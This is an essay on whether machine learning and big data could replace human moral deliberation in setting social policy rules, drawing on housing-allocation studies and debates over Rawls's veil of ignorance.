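# Can learning machines and big data replace human moral judgement in setting the rules of social policy?

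## Setting a rule, applying a rule, and what learning systems do

Social policy is the set of public rules that determine who receives help from the state, who pays for it, and whose need comes first when resources are short. Legislatures, ministries and city councils write these rules, usually after some argument about what people owe one another. In recent years, public agencies have also begun using computer systems that find patterns in large sets of records, often for narrow jobs such as estimating which tenants will lose their homes. People disagree about how far such systems could go. Some hold that choosing a general rule takes moral deliberation, which a system fitted to data cannot supply. The philosopher John Rawls pictured this deliberation as a choice behind a "veil of ignorance", made without knowing one's own place in society. Others hold that a machine could encode human values,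 imitate an impartial chooser or correct some faults in human judgement.

A city might have 3,000 applicants for 1,000 housing grants, each of which clears a tenant's rent arrears and so may stop an eviction. Before the city pays any grants, someone has to estimate who is likely to become homeless without help. Someone also has to decide whether priority goes to the people at greatest risk, those who have waited longest, families with children, or the winners of a lottery. Then someone has to work out where each applicant stands under that rule. Choosing the rule that binds all the applicants is rule-setting, and deciding what it requires in one person's case is rule application. Estimating who is likely to become homeless is prediction, a separate task that can inform either of them.

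### The same facts under different rules

Suppose one grant is left, three people remain, and everyone accepts the following (invented) figures.

| Applicant | Risk of homelessness without a grant | Risk with a grant | Time on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single man with past stays in shelters | 60% | 50% | 2 months |
| Mother of two | 30% | 5% | 5 months |
| Pensioner | 8% | 2% | 14 months |

The man gets the grant if priority goes to the person at greatest risk. The mother gets it if priority goes to the greatest reduction in risk (25 percentage points, against 10 and 6 for the others), or if children come first. The pensioner gets it if priority goes to whoever has waited longest, or to whoever will be best off afterwards. A lottery gives each of them a one in three chance. Better predictions would change the numbers in the table, but they would not settle which rule to use.

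Institutions use different rules to allocate scarce resources. In *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, the computer scientist Das (2021) points out that homelessness services in most of the United States put the people in greatest need first, battlefield medicine favours the patients whom treatment will improve most, and some selective schools take the pupils who will end up strongest. He argues that none of these rules is best everywhere. Organ waiting lists commonly favour the sickest patients, even where earlier transplants for healthier ones might produce better results overall, because people find it damaging to live in a society that could abandon them. A more accurate forecast of survival would not answer that concern, which is about how people should treat one another.

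Who gets help also depends on how strictly a rule ranks people. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares strict ranking, which serves one category fully before the next receives anything, with weighted shares, which give every category a fixed share. If the city's 3,000 applicants are 800 families and 2,200 single adults, strict ranking gives every family a grant and leaves single adults a 9% chance of one. A 70/30 split gives grants to 87.5% of families and about 14% of single adults. If the budget falls from 1,000 grants to 800, single adults get none under strict ranking, while about 11% of them still get one under the split.

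Moon and Guha ran the same comparison on shelter counts from a large North American city, with enough housing for 5% of the people in shelters. When families had strict priority, refugee claimants had a 5.5% chance of housing and everyone else had a 4.4% chance, a relative gap of 26% by their calculation. Using weighted shares instead halved the gap. Their model assumes equal treatment within each category, so the gap came entirely from the decision to favour families.

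Applying a rule is partly mechanical. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) describes a questionnaire in Los Angeles that turns answers about housing history and disability into a vulnerability score from 0 to 17. Many communities give priority to people who score above a cutoff, but caseworkers depart from the scores. In *Street-Level AI* (2025), Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues checked how well versions of the same questionnaire predicted who received intensive housing help in St. Louis. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the scores reached 0.69 for single adults, 0.53 for families and 0.51 for young people. The match was loose partly because placements depended on which homes were free that day, and partly because caseworkers used their discretion.

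### How to build a learning system

The city could hand the prediction task to a learning system, a computer system whose behaviour developers fit to data or rewards instead of writing by hand. In a real example, Vajiac, Frey and colleagues worked with Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, on a system to pick 100 tenants a month for rent assistance (*Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*, 2024).

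Vajiac and colleagues began with records of tenants facing eviction between 2012 and 2023, with about 7,000 features for each person, such as the number of past evictions or the days since a mental health crisis. Each past case also needs a label, the outcome the system is meant to predict. Their label was whether the tenant used homelessness services within the next 12 months. This is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing that matters. As they acknowledge, someone who sleeps in a car or on a friend's sofa and never visits a shelter counts as housed.

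Training then fits the system to the labels. In logistic regression, one of the simpler methods they tried, the system multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability *p* that the person will become homeless. An objective function, the quantity that training makes as large or as small as possible, measures how far these probabilities lie from what happened. The usual choice is a penalty of −log(*p*) for a person who did become homeless and −log(1−*p*) for one who did not. A tenant who became homeless after the system gave her a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the penalty, but she would have added 0.1 if the system had given her a 90% chance. The computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty.

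A low penalty on old cases proves little, because a flexible system can fit the accidents of its training data and then fail on new people. Statisticians call this overfitting, and the economist Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, describes the standard remedy, which is to hold some data back and measure the errors there. Vajiac and colleagues split their data by date, training on cases up to a given month and testing on the following year, but information from after the prediction date still reached an early version of their system. That version relied heavily on whether the county had a person's real age on file, and a service often recorded the age only when the person turned up there after that date.

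On average, about 20 of the 100 tenants at the top of the corrected list went on to use homelessness services. Picking 100 tenants at random would have found 2, an approximation of the county's first-come queue 3, and a simple ranking by most recent homelessness 15. In a live trial that did not affect the county's decisions, the figure was 22. This is good evidence that learning systems can beat a queue at finding people at risk, though the simple ranking achieved most of the same gain.

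"Big data" gives such a system records on more people and more detail about each of them, and it links records that courts, clinics, shelters and child welfare offices used to keep apart. The county could score every tenant with an eviction case, including the 50 or so in each monthly group who became homeless within the year without ever having asked for help. All of this helps with predictions about individuals. Data about whole rules are much scarcer, since a country has only a few past tax systems or benefit schemes to study. Kasy makes the same point about economic forecasting, where there is only one United States after the 2008 crisis to learn from.

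A reinforcement learning system takes an action, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. Because it generates its own data by acting, it needs no file of past cases with known outcomes and can try allocations that no official has used, though its designers still choose the reward. In the housing case, it might spread the first month's grants over different kinds of applicant, observe who was still housed some months later, and send more of the later grants to the groups they had helped most. *No Data in the Void* (Kasy, 2019) discusses a simple relative of this method, the "multi-armed bandit", and an experiment Kasy and colleagues ran on job-search help for refugees in Jordan. Kasy notes that an experiment meant to measure effects precisely should split people evenly between the options, while one meant to benefit its own participants should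 move quickly to whatever seems to be working.

Developers train language models to predict the next word across something close to the whole internet, then train them further to produce answers that human raters mark as helpful or harmless. Kasy argues that the owner's values enter most openly at this later stage. The city would not need labels of its own. An official could paste in two households' files and ask which household should come first, or ask for a priority rule with a written justification. Pokharel and colleagues tested ranking with two small open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the same model ranked the same households twice, the correlation between its two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48 (1 would mean an identical order), and agreement with the official scores was weak or negative. Those models were already modest in 2025, so the figures are a poor guide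 to current models, but they show why fluent answers don't prove that a model is applying a stable rule.

### Where human choices enter

People still decide what the system is for. In the housing case, they first choose the label it will predict. "Used a shelter within a year" and "slept anywhere unsafe within five years" would put different tenants at the top of the list. The label also determines whom the system finds easily. In Allegheny County, the best model identified 55% of those who had been homeless before but only 4% of those who became homeless for the first time. In one month's group, over 80% of the people who got help through the existing process had never been homeless. Moving from the queue to the risk list would therefore shift money from people who had never been homeless to people who had, whether or not anyone had argued for that.

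Setting a rule also requires choosing its objective, such as giving grants to the people at greatest risk or to those who would gain most. A risk score supports the first objective but does not show whom a grant would help most. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, illustrate the difference with two simple decisions. Deciding whether to carry an umbrella requires only a prediction of rain, while deciding whether to pay for a rain dance requires knowing whether dancing *causes* rain. A greatest-gain rule needs this causal knowledge, but even with it, someone must still choose between helping the poorest and helping those who would gain most. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, used machine learning to identify both groups among households in a Kenyan cash-transfer programme. Targeting by poverty alone looked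 unattractive under standard criteria unless the planner's preferences were extremely redistributive. The data measured this trade-off, but the planner's preference for redistribution was an input to the analysis.

The city can err by paying for someone who would have kept her home anyway, or by refusing someone who ends up on the street. Suppose the budget has no limit and a grant always works. If a missed case is given weight *M* and an unneeded grant weight *W*, the city should pay whenever the predicted risk is above *W*/(*M*+*W*). A council that thinks a miss is nine times as bad as an unneeded grant would set the threshold at 10%, or at 20% if it thinks a miss is four times as bad. With exactly 1,000 grants, the cutoff is the score of the thousandth person in the ranking, and the council instead has to weigh whose missed case is worse. If a missed family counts double, a parent at 30%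 risk ranks level with a single adult at 60%.

Kasy's 2019 essay generalises this point. Anyone who turns data into policy needs an objective function, a set of options to consider, and assumptions about how the data relate to the world. The data cannot supply these, but once they are in place, he writes, choosing a policy is "a reasonably straightforward math problem". The set of options is easy to overlook. A system that compares ways of handing out 1,000 grants will never recommend 3,000 grants, or a cap on rents. Narrow objectives also do damage. In Kasy's example, an employment agency maximises the share of its proposed matches that end in a job, and so pushes people into work for which they are overqualified. He concludes that value judgements belong in public debate and a democratic process, and adds that a majority vote cannot replace judgement either.

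In practice, agencies often skip the debate because the choice looks technical. More than half of the algorithms in *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) predicted risk, and the reviewers observed that these tools did not separate assessing risk from allocating help. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that systems built for prediction are policy interventions once they are in use. A city that buys a risk score and pays the people with the highest scores first has adopted the greatest-risk rule. The economist Autor (2026), reviewing Kasy's book on the subject, thinks ordinary citizens can understand which objective, data and choices are at stake.

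Kasy's argument shows that records of what happened to tenants cannot settle what a city should aim at, but it leaves open whether a system could arrive at an aim in some other way, for instance from records of what people think is fair. Das mentions projects in which people build models of their own views and the models then vote. Somebody still has to make a value judgement about whose views count and how to combine them, but that may be easier to agree on than the aim itself. *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, another review of the book, objects that the book's focus on predictive systems leaves open what follows for generative and agentic ones. A language model can at least propose an objective and produce arguments for it.

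### What "replace" can mean

In this report, moral judgement means weighing people's competing claims and giving reasons for the result. Some writers require more. Malik (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Judgment*, takes up the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's distinction between reckoning, which is calculation over data, and judgement, which requires caring about what is at stake. Malik gives the example of reopening schools during the Covid-19 pandemic. Even if ministers had known every infection rate for certain, they would still have had to balance illness against lost education. The example is convincing, but if judgement requires caring by definition, and machines do not care, as Smith holds, then the question is settled before anyone examines what the machines produce. The definition used here leaves open whether a system could weigh the claims and give the reasons.

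The question is then whether a learning system could take over rule-setting and choose between greatest risk, longest wait, children first and a lottery without people weighing the applicants' claims. It could do this to different degrees. It could advise the council by showing who would win and lose under each rule, or draft a rule for the council to rewrite. It could also choose a rule that takes effect once the council approves it, or make a final decision that nobody is entitled to overturn.

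An argument against one of these roles may not apply to the others. The objection that citizens must be able to vote out whoever makes the rules excludes final decisions by machine but hardly affects advice. Unstable rankings are a serious fault in a system that decides, but a smaller one in a system that drafts text for people to check line by line. The Allegheny County developers claimed only an advisory role for their list, and only in applying rules. It was to inform social workers, who would stay in charge. But even advice can change the judgement it is supposed to serve. In an experiment that Pokharel and colleagues describe, 458 lay people chose which of two homeless households should get the better housing. Seeing risk predictions moved undecided participants towards the household more likely to do well, and strengthened the preferences of those who already leaned one way.

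## The argument for human deliberation behind a veil of ignorance

Letting machines set rules is appealing partly because it promises impartiality. *The Law and Big Data* describes a vision in which machines analyse vast amounts of data to calibrate laws to policy objectives and remove human bias and incompetence. The case for leaving rule-setting to people draws on a different remedy for bias, John Rawls's veil of ignorance, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

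### How the original position works

The original position is an imagined meeting where the parties must agree on principles for their society's basic institutions, such as its constitution, property law and economy. They choose behind a veil of ignorance, so they do not know their class, wealth, race, gender, talents or religion, or even what they value in life, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains. They also do not know their society's history or how rich it is. They do know general facts from economics, psychology and other sciences, and they know that everyone needs certain "primary social goods", including liberties, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. Each party tries to secure these goods for the person they represent, much as a trustee would.

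Rawls explained the point of this ignorance by comparing his meeting with the social contract of John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher. Locke's parties know everything about themselves, so rich men can use their bargaining position, and everyone else, including all the women, might rationally give up equal political rights to gain the benefits of government. Rawls blamed this result on the parties' knowledge of themselves. In the housing example, the pensioner has a reason to want a rule that favours the longest wait, and the mother one that favours children. Behind the veil, neither could tailor the rule to her own case, and both would have to think about every applicant's position because it might be their own.

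Rawls argued that the parties would settle on two principles, which Westerstrand (2024) sets out in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*. Under the first, each person has an equal right to a fully adequate set of basic liberties, compatible with the same liberties for all. Under the second, social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if they attach to positions open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity and bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. The liberties have priority, so a society may not trade them for higher incomes. The condition about the least advantaged is known as the difference principle. The following invented example shows how it works, using yearly incomes in thousands for three groups of equal size.

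| Economic scheme | Poorest third | Middle third | Richest third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Moderate inequality | 24 | 34 | 50 | 36 |
| Steep inequality | 20 | 45 | 85 | 50 |

The difference principle favours moderate inequality, because the poorest third do best under it. Rawls's parties cannot estimate their chances of landing in each group, so he thought they would use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. The economist John Harsanyi instead favoured the highest average, because his chooser assumes an equal chance of being anyone.

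The parties must also choose principles that everyone can know about, a condition called publicity. Grace and Bamford (2020), in *'AI Theory of Justice'*, quote Rawls's remark that in a well-ordered society "there is also a public understanding as to what is just and unjust". They infer that citizens need to be able to scrutinise and challenge any algorithm that informs decisions about them. Finally, the agreement is permanent, so nobody should accept a principle they might be unable to live by once the veil lifts. A principle that left some tenants permanently homeless to house a larger number of others might produce a better total, but the party choosing it could turn out to be one of the homeless tenants.

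In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls lifts the veil of ignorance in stages. Behind the full veil, people choose only general principles. They then move on to a constitution, to legislation, and finally to individual cases, such as who gets a housing grant. His ideal legislators know the general facts about their society but not their own places in it, while judges and officials applying the rules know everything relevant to a case. Setting the rules of social policy belongs to the legislative stage, so a city council could use any statistics about who becomes homeless, as long as its members did not choose rules to suit themselves.

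### The argument in steps

No published text appears to set out the whole argument against letting machines set the rules, although several writers defend parts of it. The version below is a reconstruction.

1. Setting social rules means ranking people's claims against one another.
2. People can justify a ranking only if everyone could agree to it from an impartial standpoint.
3. Learning systems extract from data what people have done or preferred.
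4. No record of what people have done or preferred settles what they ought to do.

Therefore, learning systems cannot replace the deliberation that justifies social rules.

The conclusion is stronger than these premises allow. If they are true, a record cannot justify a rule on its own, but a system might still find, even by luck, a rule to which everyone could agree. Rawls's agreement is also hypothetical. He treated the original position as a thought experiment that helps people work out what they already think, and its principles don't depend on anyone having actually met to agree on them. If it is enough that the people bound by a rule *could* agree to it, they need not have written it.

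To close this gap, the argument needs the further premise that the people bound by the rules must do some of the weighing themselves. Rawls gives this premise some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, he separated the artificial parties in the thought experiment from "you and me", the real people who have to judge whether the resulting principles fit their considered convictions. He called this back-and-forth between convictions and principles "reflective equilibrium". People would still have to check a machine's proposal in this way, but checking a proposal is a smaller job than writing one.

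### Do all social rules rank people?

Kasy gives the clearest defence of the view that setting rules means ranking people's claims. Economists often use a social welfare function to compare policies. This is a formula that turns everyone's situation into one score. A simple one multiplies each person's gain by a "welfare weight" and adds up the results. Giving £100 to a homeless person then beats giving £300 to a millionaire only if the homeless person's weight is more than three times the millionaire's. Before anyone can calculate a score, someone has to choose the weights, decide how to measure how well off people are, and decide who counts (immigrants, future generations and animals are the contested cases).

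Kasy also shows that what looks like a finding can depend on a ranking of who deserves help. In the 1990s, the United States expanded the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low-paid workers. Economists celebrated the policy because it redistributed money to poor workers and also led more people to take jobs. Kasy points out that the second effect is an advantage only if one thinks that poor people who work deserve more help than poor people who don't. A conventional utilitarian calculation, which counts everyone's welfare and ignores desert, would favour an unconditional basic income.

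Rules about benefits, taxes and housing nearly always rank some people above others, though a rule about which side of the road to drive on may not. Fernández-Villaverde (2020), in *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence*, argues that machine learning will help with public policy but will not replace simple rules, such as first possession and voluntary exchange, as its foundation. He reaches a conclusion close to that of the reconstructed argument without using a veil of ignorance. But his rules also favour some people over others. First possession benefits whoever arrived first, as a waiting list does, and Kasy notes that leaving decisions to the market gives people weight in proportion to their disposable income.

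### From what people do to what they ought to do

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from statements about what *is* to statements about what *ought* to be without explaining the step. The legal researcher De Abreu Duarte, in *AI, Hume and a guillotine*, illustrates the problem with a dog that bites a child in the Boboli gardens. The conclusion that the gardens should ban dogs off the leash follows only with the added belief that children's safety matters. The bite alone is not enough, because police train dogs to bite and people accept this in some situations. In the same way, a record showing that caseworkers housed families first in 90% of cases does not establish that families *should* come first without the added judgement that the caseworkers were right.

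Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers three ways developers might try to avoid making moral judgements themselves. A system could imitate a moral expert, infer people's values from large records of their behaviour, or emerge from a simulation in which developers keep whichever agents behave best. He finds that each method still requires a moral judgement. Someone must first identify the expert, decide whose behaviour to include in the records (and whether to include that of sociopaths), or say what makes one agent more moral than another. People could also be mistaken in what they do and believe. He concludes that "AI cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices".

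In practice, a system trained on past decisions risks preserving old norms. De Abreu Duarte imagines one trained on thousands of earlier PhD applications, with photographs, which finds that successful candidates had high grades, came from top universities and were white. This system moves from one "is" to another, because it only describes who succeeded before. The "ought" comes in when a university uses that description to choose its next students. The economist Coyle (2018) makes a similar point about official statistics, which describe present society in terms of what their compilers consider important. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which presents Delphi, a system trained to give moral verdicts, acknowledges this limit. It calls Delphi a snapshot of its training data and warns against relying on possibly obsolete data to shape the future.

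Rawls also made his veil so thick because he wanted principles that could criticise existing desires. He therefore excluded those desires from the deliberation. A utilitarian observer who knows everyone's desires, and is ignorant only of his or her own identity, would count racist preferences along with all the others, even where segregation had produced those preferences. A system that learns policy from what people currently want also relies on the desires that Rawls excluded.

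Hume's point has some limits. The philosopher John Searle argued that certain facts do create obligations, since someone who has promised to pay five dollars ought to pay. If the city had promised grants to everyone who registered by June, the record of that promise would matter a great deal. But it would not show whether the promise was wise or what the next scheme should look like. The worry about frozen norms also has limits. It is serious for a system fitted to caseworkers' past decisions, but less so for a language model, whose training text includes centuries of argument against the practices of the day.

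More importantly, Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" applies equally to people. A council that knows every fact about homelessness still needs a value before it can choose a rule. Its members bring their own values, and developers can give a system values too, for instance as written principles. So the claim that records do not settle what ought to be done seems right, but it shows only that values have to come from somewhere else.

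### Where people get their values

A council member's values came from parents, schools, neighbours and perhaps a church. If learning from one's surroundings disqualifies a machine, it should disqualify people too. Rawls himself thought that without society people would have only undeveloped capacities for reason, morality and even language. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) treats this kind of learning as a strength. It argues that regulators who apply broad legal principles already rely on an implicit picture of what is morally acceptable, and that the success of deep learning suggests such implicit standards capture morality better than hard rules do. Seo and Thorson, in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, go further and place humans and present-day AI in the same class of computing entities.

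Defenders of the argument can reply that people absorb values but can also criticise them, and that this capacity is what matters. Rawls describes citizens as able to form, revise and pursue a conception of a good life, and as having a sense of justice that lets them cooperate on fair terms. Someone raised to believe that unmarried mothers deserve less help can meet a few of them, listen to an argument and change her mind.

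Perhaps machines could have that capacity. The philosopher Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that artificial agents could remain uncertain about the goals people give them, notice accumulating evidence of harm or bias, and suspend a goal or seek advice. This was a proposal, not a report of a working system. People would also have to teach such an agent what counts as harm, just as they have to teach children.

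The claim that learning systems extract what people have done or preferred is also too narrow. It does not fit reinforcement learning, where people supply the reward. According to Gabriel, reinforcement learning suits some moral theories better than others. A system that maximises a reward resembles a utilitarian, who tries to produce the greatest total happiness, but it is harder to build in rights that nobody may violate for the sake of the total. He added that theories based on agreement require an agent to understand what a reason is and to test it, which most systems could not do in 2020. Current language models produce reasons and objections fluently, so the question now is whether those reasons explain the rules they propose.

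This weakens the argument. Defenders can repair the premise by saying that learning systems depend on data or rewards that people have chosen, and that these choices need justification. But the contrast between people and machines then rests on how well each can examine what it has learned, rather than on a difference between learning and reasoning, and only evidence about particular systems could settle that.

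### Objections to the veil

The other disputed premise is that people can justify a ranking only if everyone could agree to it from an impartial standpoint. Most of the criticism concerns Rawls's version of that standpoint.

The economist Amartya Sen doubts that impartial people would agree on one set of principles. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he imagines three children claiming the same flute. One is the only child who can play it, another has no toys, and the third made the flute herself. Each has a serious claim that does not depend on bias. Rawls makes agreement easier by having the parties choose from a list of established conceptions of justice, but philosophers who use a veil still disagree about the result. Harsanyi concludes that people behind it would maximize average welfare, while Lara Buchak concludes that they would give extra weight to the worst off without always putting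 them first. Sen's objection therefore seems largely right, and it applies to anyone who expects the veil to produce a single answer, whether they plan to hold a meeting or write a program.

Sen also thinks a theory of perfect justice is unnecessary, just as one does not need to know that Everest is the highest mountain to compare the heights of two others. Rawls replies that people need principles for a just society to say how far the existing one falls short. Sen's argument is stronger for a council choosing between a waiting list and a lottery, because its members can often agree that one rule is worse without agreeing on an ideal housing system.

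Michael Sandel argues that people behind the veil cannot make a rational choice about justice without knowing the commitments and communities that give their lives a purpose. Rawlsians answer that people can know they will need security, liberty and an income without knowing their final aims. They treat the parties as a device for setting out which reasons are relevant, so the parties' personal histories are left out. This works well for basic rights but less well for a rule that puts families ahead of single adults, because how much weight family life deserves is the sort of value that the veil hides.

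The feminist philosopher Susan Okin objected that Rawls had described the parties as "heads of families", which left wives unrepresented, and that he had assumed the family was just. Rawlsians reply that no party knows his or her sex, and Rawls later found a way to protect future generations without heads of families. Rawls also wrote that a wife's work raising children should legally entitle her to an equal share of her husband's income during the marriage. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he left unclear which legal rights would follow while the couple remained married. This gap matters for social policy because officials must decide whether to assess benefits by person or by household.

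Charles Mills objects to what the parties behind the veil forget about history. They choose principles for a society in which everyone complies with justice, while actual societies have long records of racial injustice. He argues that people cannot use such principles to work out how to compensate the victims of that injustice. Rawlsians reply that people can use the principles to identify the injustice, and a further theory that takes the facts into account to work out the repair. On that view, repair depends on detailed historical records. Learning systems could help to assemble these, for example by tracing which neighbourhoods a housing authority had passed over, but the records would not determine how much compensation anyone was due.

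The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a way to keep the premise without the veil. He thinks Rawls's self-interested choosers distract from the real justification, which is that people living together could reasonably accept the principles. In his own theory, a rule is justified if nobody could reasonably reject it, and people can apply this test while knowing exactly who they are. Rawls objected that people with full information would agree only on a few obvious cases. With or without the veil, the reconstructed argument requires people to justify rules to those who must live under them, and most objections to the veil don't apply to this requirement.

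### Calculation and judgement

Some critics of machine decision-making do not rely on impartial agreement. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, separated deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement formed by a human life. He thought people should not hand some tasks to computers, including those of a judge in court, even if computers could perform them. Brian Cantwell Smith, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), argues that machines can reckon but lack judgement. He thinks judgement requires a commitment to the actual world and to getting things right about it.

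Rawls came to a similar view of his own argument. He at first hoped to make it strictly deductive, "a kind of moral geometry", but later accepted that there were too many considerations for that, and that weighing them depends "on judgment informed and guided by reasoning". An essay in the Catalan journal IDEES likewise calls it a common misreading to think that rational choice theory dictates his conclusion. If it did, a short program could derive the principles from the parties' preferences.

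But a learning system may be able to do a task that can't be done by deduction. The programs of Weizenbaum's day followed steps that someone had written out, whereas learning systems combine thousands of considerations without an explicit rule for each. Rawls's remark is therefore stronger evidence against those older programs than against learning systems. Smith's point about commitment still stands, but it concerns the basis of a decision, and a tenant might reasonably care more about whether the decision is good.

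Weizenbaum's position does not depend on what machines can do, so it is harder to overturn by building a better one. Rawls's requirement that people be able to live by what they agreed to helps explain it. A council member who votes for a strict waiting list may one day be on it, has to defend it to neighbours, and can lose her seat over it. A learning system pays no rent and cannot commit to accepting a rule that turns out badly for it, which is a reason for people to make the final choice.

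### What happens to people who stop judging

Aristotle thought that people acquire practical wisdom (*phronesis*) by practice. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that people become just by doing just things, and that they learn to weigh the details of a case by judging many cases. If a machine does the judging, they may lose the habit, even if its decisions are fairer than theirs.

Rigid rules can take away the practice of judgement even when no machine is involved. In *Practical Wisdom* (2011), Barry Schwartz and Kenneth Sharpe describe how Lois Forer, a Pennsylvania judge, sentenced a man who had robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. He had lost his job and feared he could not feed his family. Forer gave him less than the minimum sentence and let him work during the day to support them. He served his time and found a new job, but a higher court ordered Forer to impose the minimum, and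 she resigned. Her resignation doesn't show that judges lose their skill under such rules, but the case does show that the rules had removed her freedom to fit the sentence to the man's circumstances.

The Aristotelian worry best fits people who apply rules, as Forer did, because a caseworker may make hundreds of decisions a year, while few people ever draft a benefit rule. In *Wrong side of the tracks*, the complexity scientist DeDeo (2014) extends the concern to public life, warning that people who don't understand how machines change decision-making will become less able to raise and resolve ethical questions in public. Coyle (2022) also argues, in *Socializing Data*, that the need for trust and human deliberation grows as digital technology reorganises society, partly because data leave out much of life.

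An obvious objection to the Aristotelian argument is that people whom human officials have treated badly have little reason to accept worse decisions so that officials can stay in practice. The strength of this objection depends on how much fairer the machine is and how quickly the skill fades, and the argument includes no estimate of either. The argument also assumes that people would not practise elsewhere, such as in families, juries or voluntary work. In rule-setting, the risk would depend on how the council handled a system's proposals. Members would keep practising if they debated each proposal and sometimes rejected one, but they would lose the habit if they approved everything, even though they formally kept the final vote.

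## The reply that a machine could reason behind the veil

Rawls's description of the original position makes it look like a task for a single mind. The parties have the same information and are equally rational, so the same arguments convince all of them. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), he concludes that we can view their agreement "from the standpoint of one person selected at random". He pictures a referee who carries proposals between the parties and forbids coalitions, but says the referee would have nothing to do, since people who don't know their own interests cannot bargain over them. Anyone can "simulate the deliberations" at any time by reasoning within the same limits, and it must make no difference who does so.

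If it makes no difference who reasons behind the veil, perhaps a machine could do it. A machine has no class, children or savings, so it has no advantage of its own to protect. On this view, social rules still need an impartial justification, but people don't have to produce it.

### Computing a social contract

Under one proposal, a state would compute its entire social contract with game theory and AI. Using national records, a computer would map the courses a life can take through school, work, illness and family. It could measure each course in disability-adjusted life years, which count the healthy years people lose to illness, disability and early death. It would then choose how to distribute people across these lives, as if from behind the veil. Rawls's theory seems to suit this treatment better than most philosophers' theories do, because maximin is already a mathematical rule.

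In a traffic problem that illustrates the idea, people travel from birth to death by one of two roads. Everyone on the wide road loses 10 healthy years. The loss on the narrow road rises with crowding, from almost nothing when few people use it to 10 years when everybody does. The narrow road is never worse than the wide one, so selfish travellers all take it and all lose 10 years. If they split evenly between the roads, those on the wide road would lose 10 years and those on the narrow road would lose 5, an average of 7.5. In the proposal, this average saving of 2.5 years is the benefit of the veil of ignorance.

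The arithmetic is right, but the calculation does not follow Rawls's maximin rule. The worst-off person loses 10 years however the travellers divide, so maximin gives no reason to prefer one division to another. The calculation minimises the *average* loss, which is closer to what Harsanyi defended against Rawls. Whoever chose the average as the objective had already chosen between two theories of justice before the computer started.

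The proposal also treats the worst-off and the rest of society as opponents in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in such a game, the highest payoff a player can guarantee herself equals the lowest payoff her opponent can hold her to, and computers can find it efficiently. But the difference principle matters most where gains are not zero-sum, because it permits inequalities that also leave the poorest better off. By the proposal's own account, suitable data are mostly lacking, and it does not specify who would decide which lives are acceptable or whether people could veto the result.

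Rawls had considered game theory himself and found it inadequate. He discusses the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite's analysis of two musicians, Matthew, a trumpeter, and Luke, a pianist. Matthew would rather they both play at once than have neither play, while Luke prefers silence to both playing. This gives Matthew the stronger threat, so under Braithwaite's calculation he gets 26 evenings of playing to Luke's 17. Rawls thought this result was clearly wrong because it reflected each man's power to make trouble for the other. A modern computer could solve far harder bargaining problems, but its solutions would be no fairer than the bargainers' starting positions.

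Rawls was also wary of principles whose choice depends on "elaborate calculations", because he thought citizens should be able to see the reasons for a principle themselves. That is a reason not to derive the first principles of justice from millions of simulated societies. It is a weaker objection to using a machine to draft a tax schedule, because Rawls lets legislators use detailed facts about their society, and few taxpayers could work out the reasons for the present schedule either.

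### Three places and two policies

Suppose a society has three equally large groups, and someone behind the veil is equally likely to land in each. The groups' yearly incomes, in thousands, are 10, 50 and 60 under policy A, and 25, 35 and 45 under policy B. Moving from A to B raises the poorest group's income by 15 and lowers each of the other groups' incomes by 15.

| Way of scoring the policies | Policy A (10, 50, 60) | Policy B (25, 35, 45) | Better policy |
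|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | 40 | 35 | A |
| Lowest income (maximin) | 10 | 25 | B |
| Sum of square roots | 17.98 | 17.62 | A |
| Sum of logarithms | 10.31 | 10.58 | B |

Each row uses a different social welfare function. Square roots and logarithms both reflect the idea that extra money matters more to someone who has little. An extra pound for a person on 10 counts six times as much as one for a person on 60 with logarithms, but only about 2.4 times as much with square roots. A and B almost tie with cube roots (9.753 for A and 9.752 for B), and B scores higher with fourth roots. The incomes are the same throughout, so measuring them more accurately would not show which formula to use.

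Harsanyi (1975) argues in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?* that people in the original position should maximise expected utility. Each person multiplies the value of each outcome to her by its probability and adds up the results. Since she has no reason to think one place more likely than another, she gives each of the three places a probability of one third. This leads to a form of utilitarianism, but not necessarily to the policy with the highest average income. Under Harsanyi's method, a person who values income by its square root picks policy A, while one who values it by its logarithm picks policy B.

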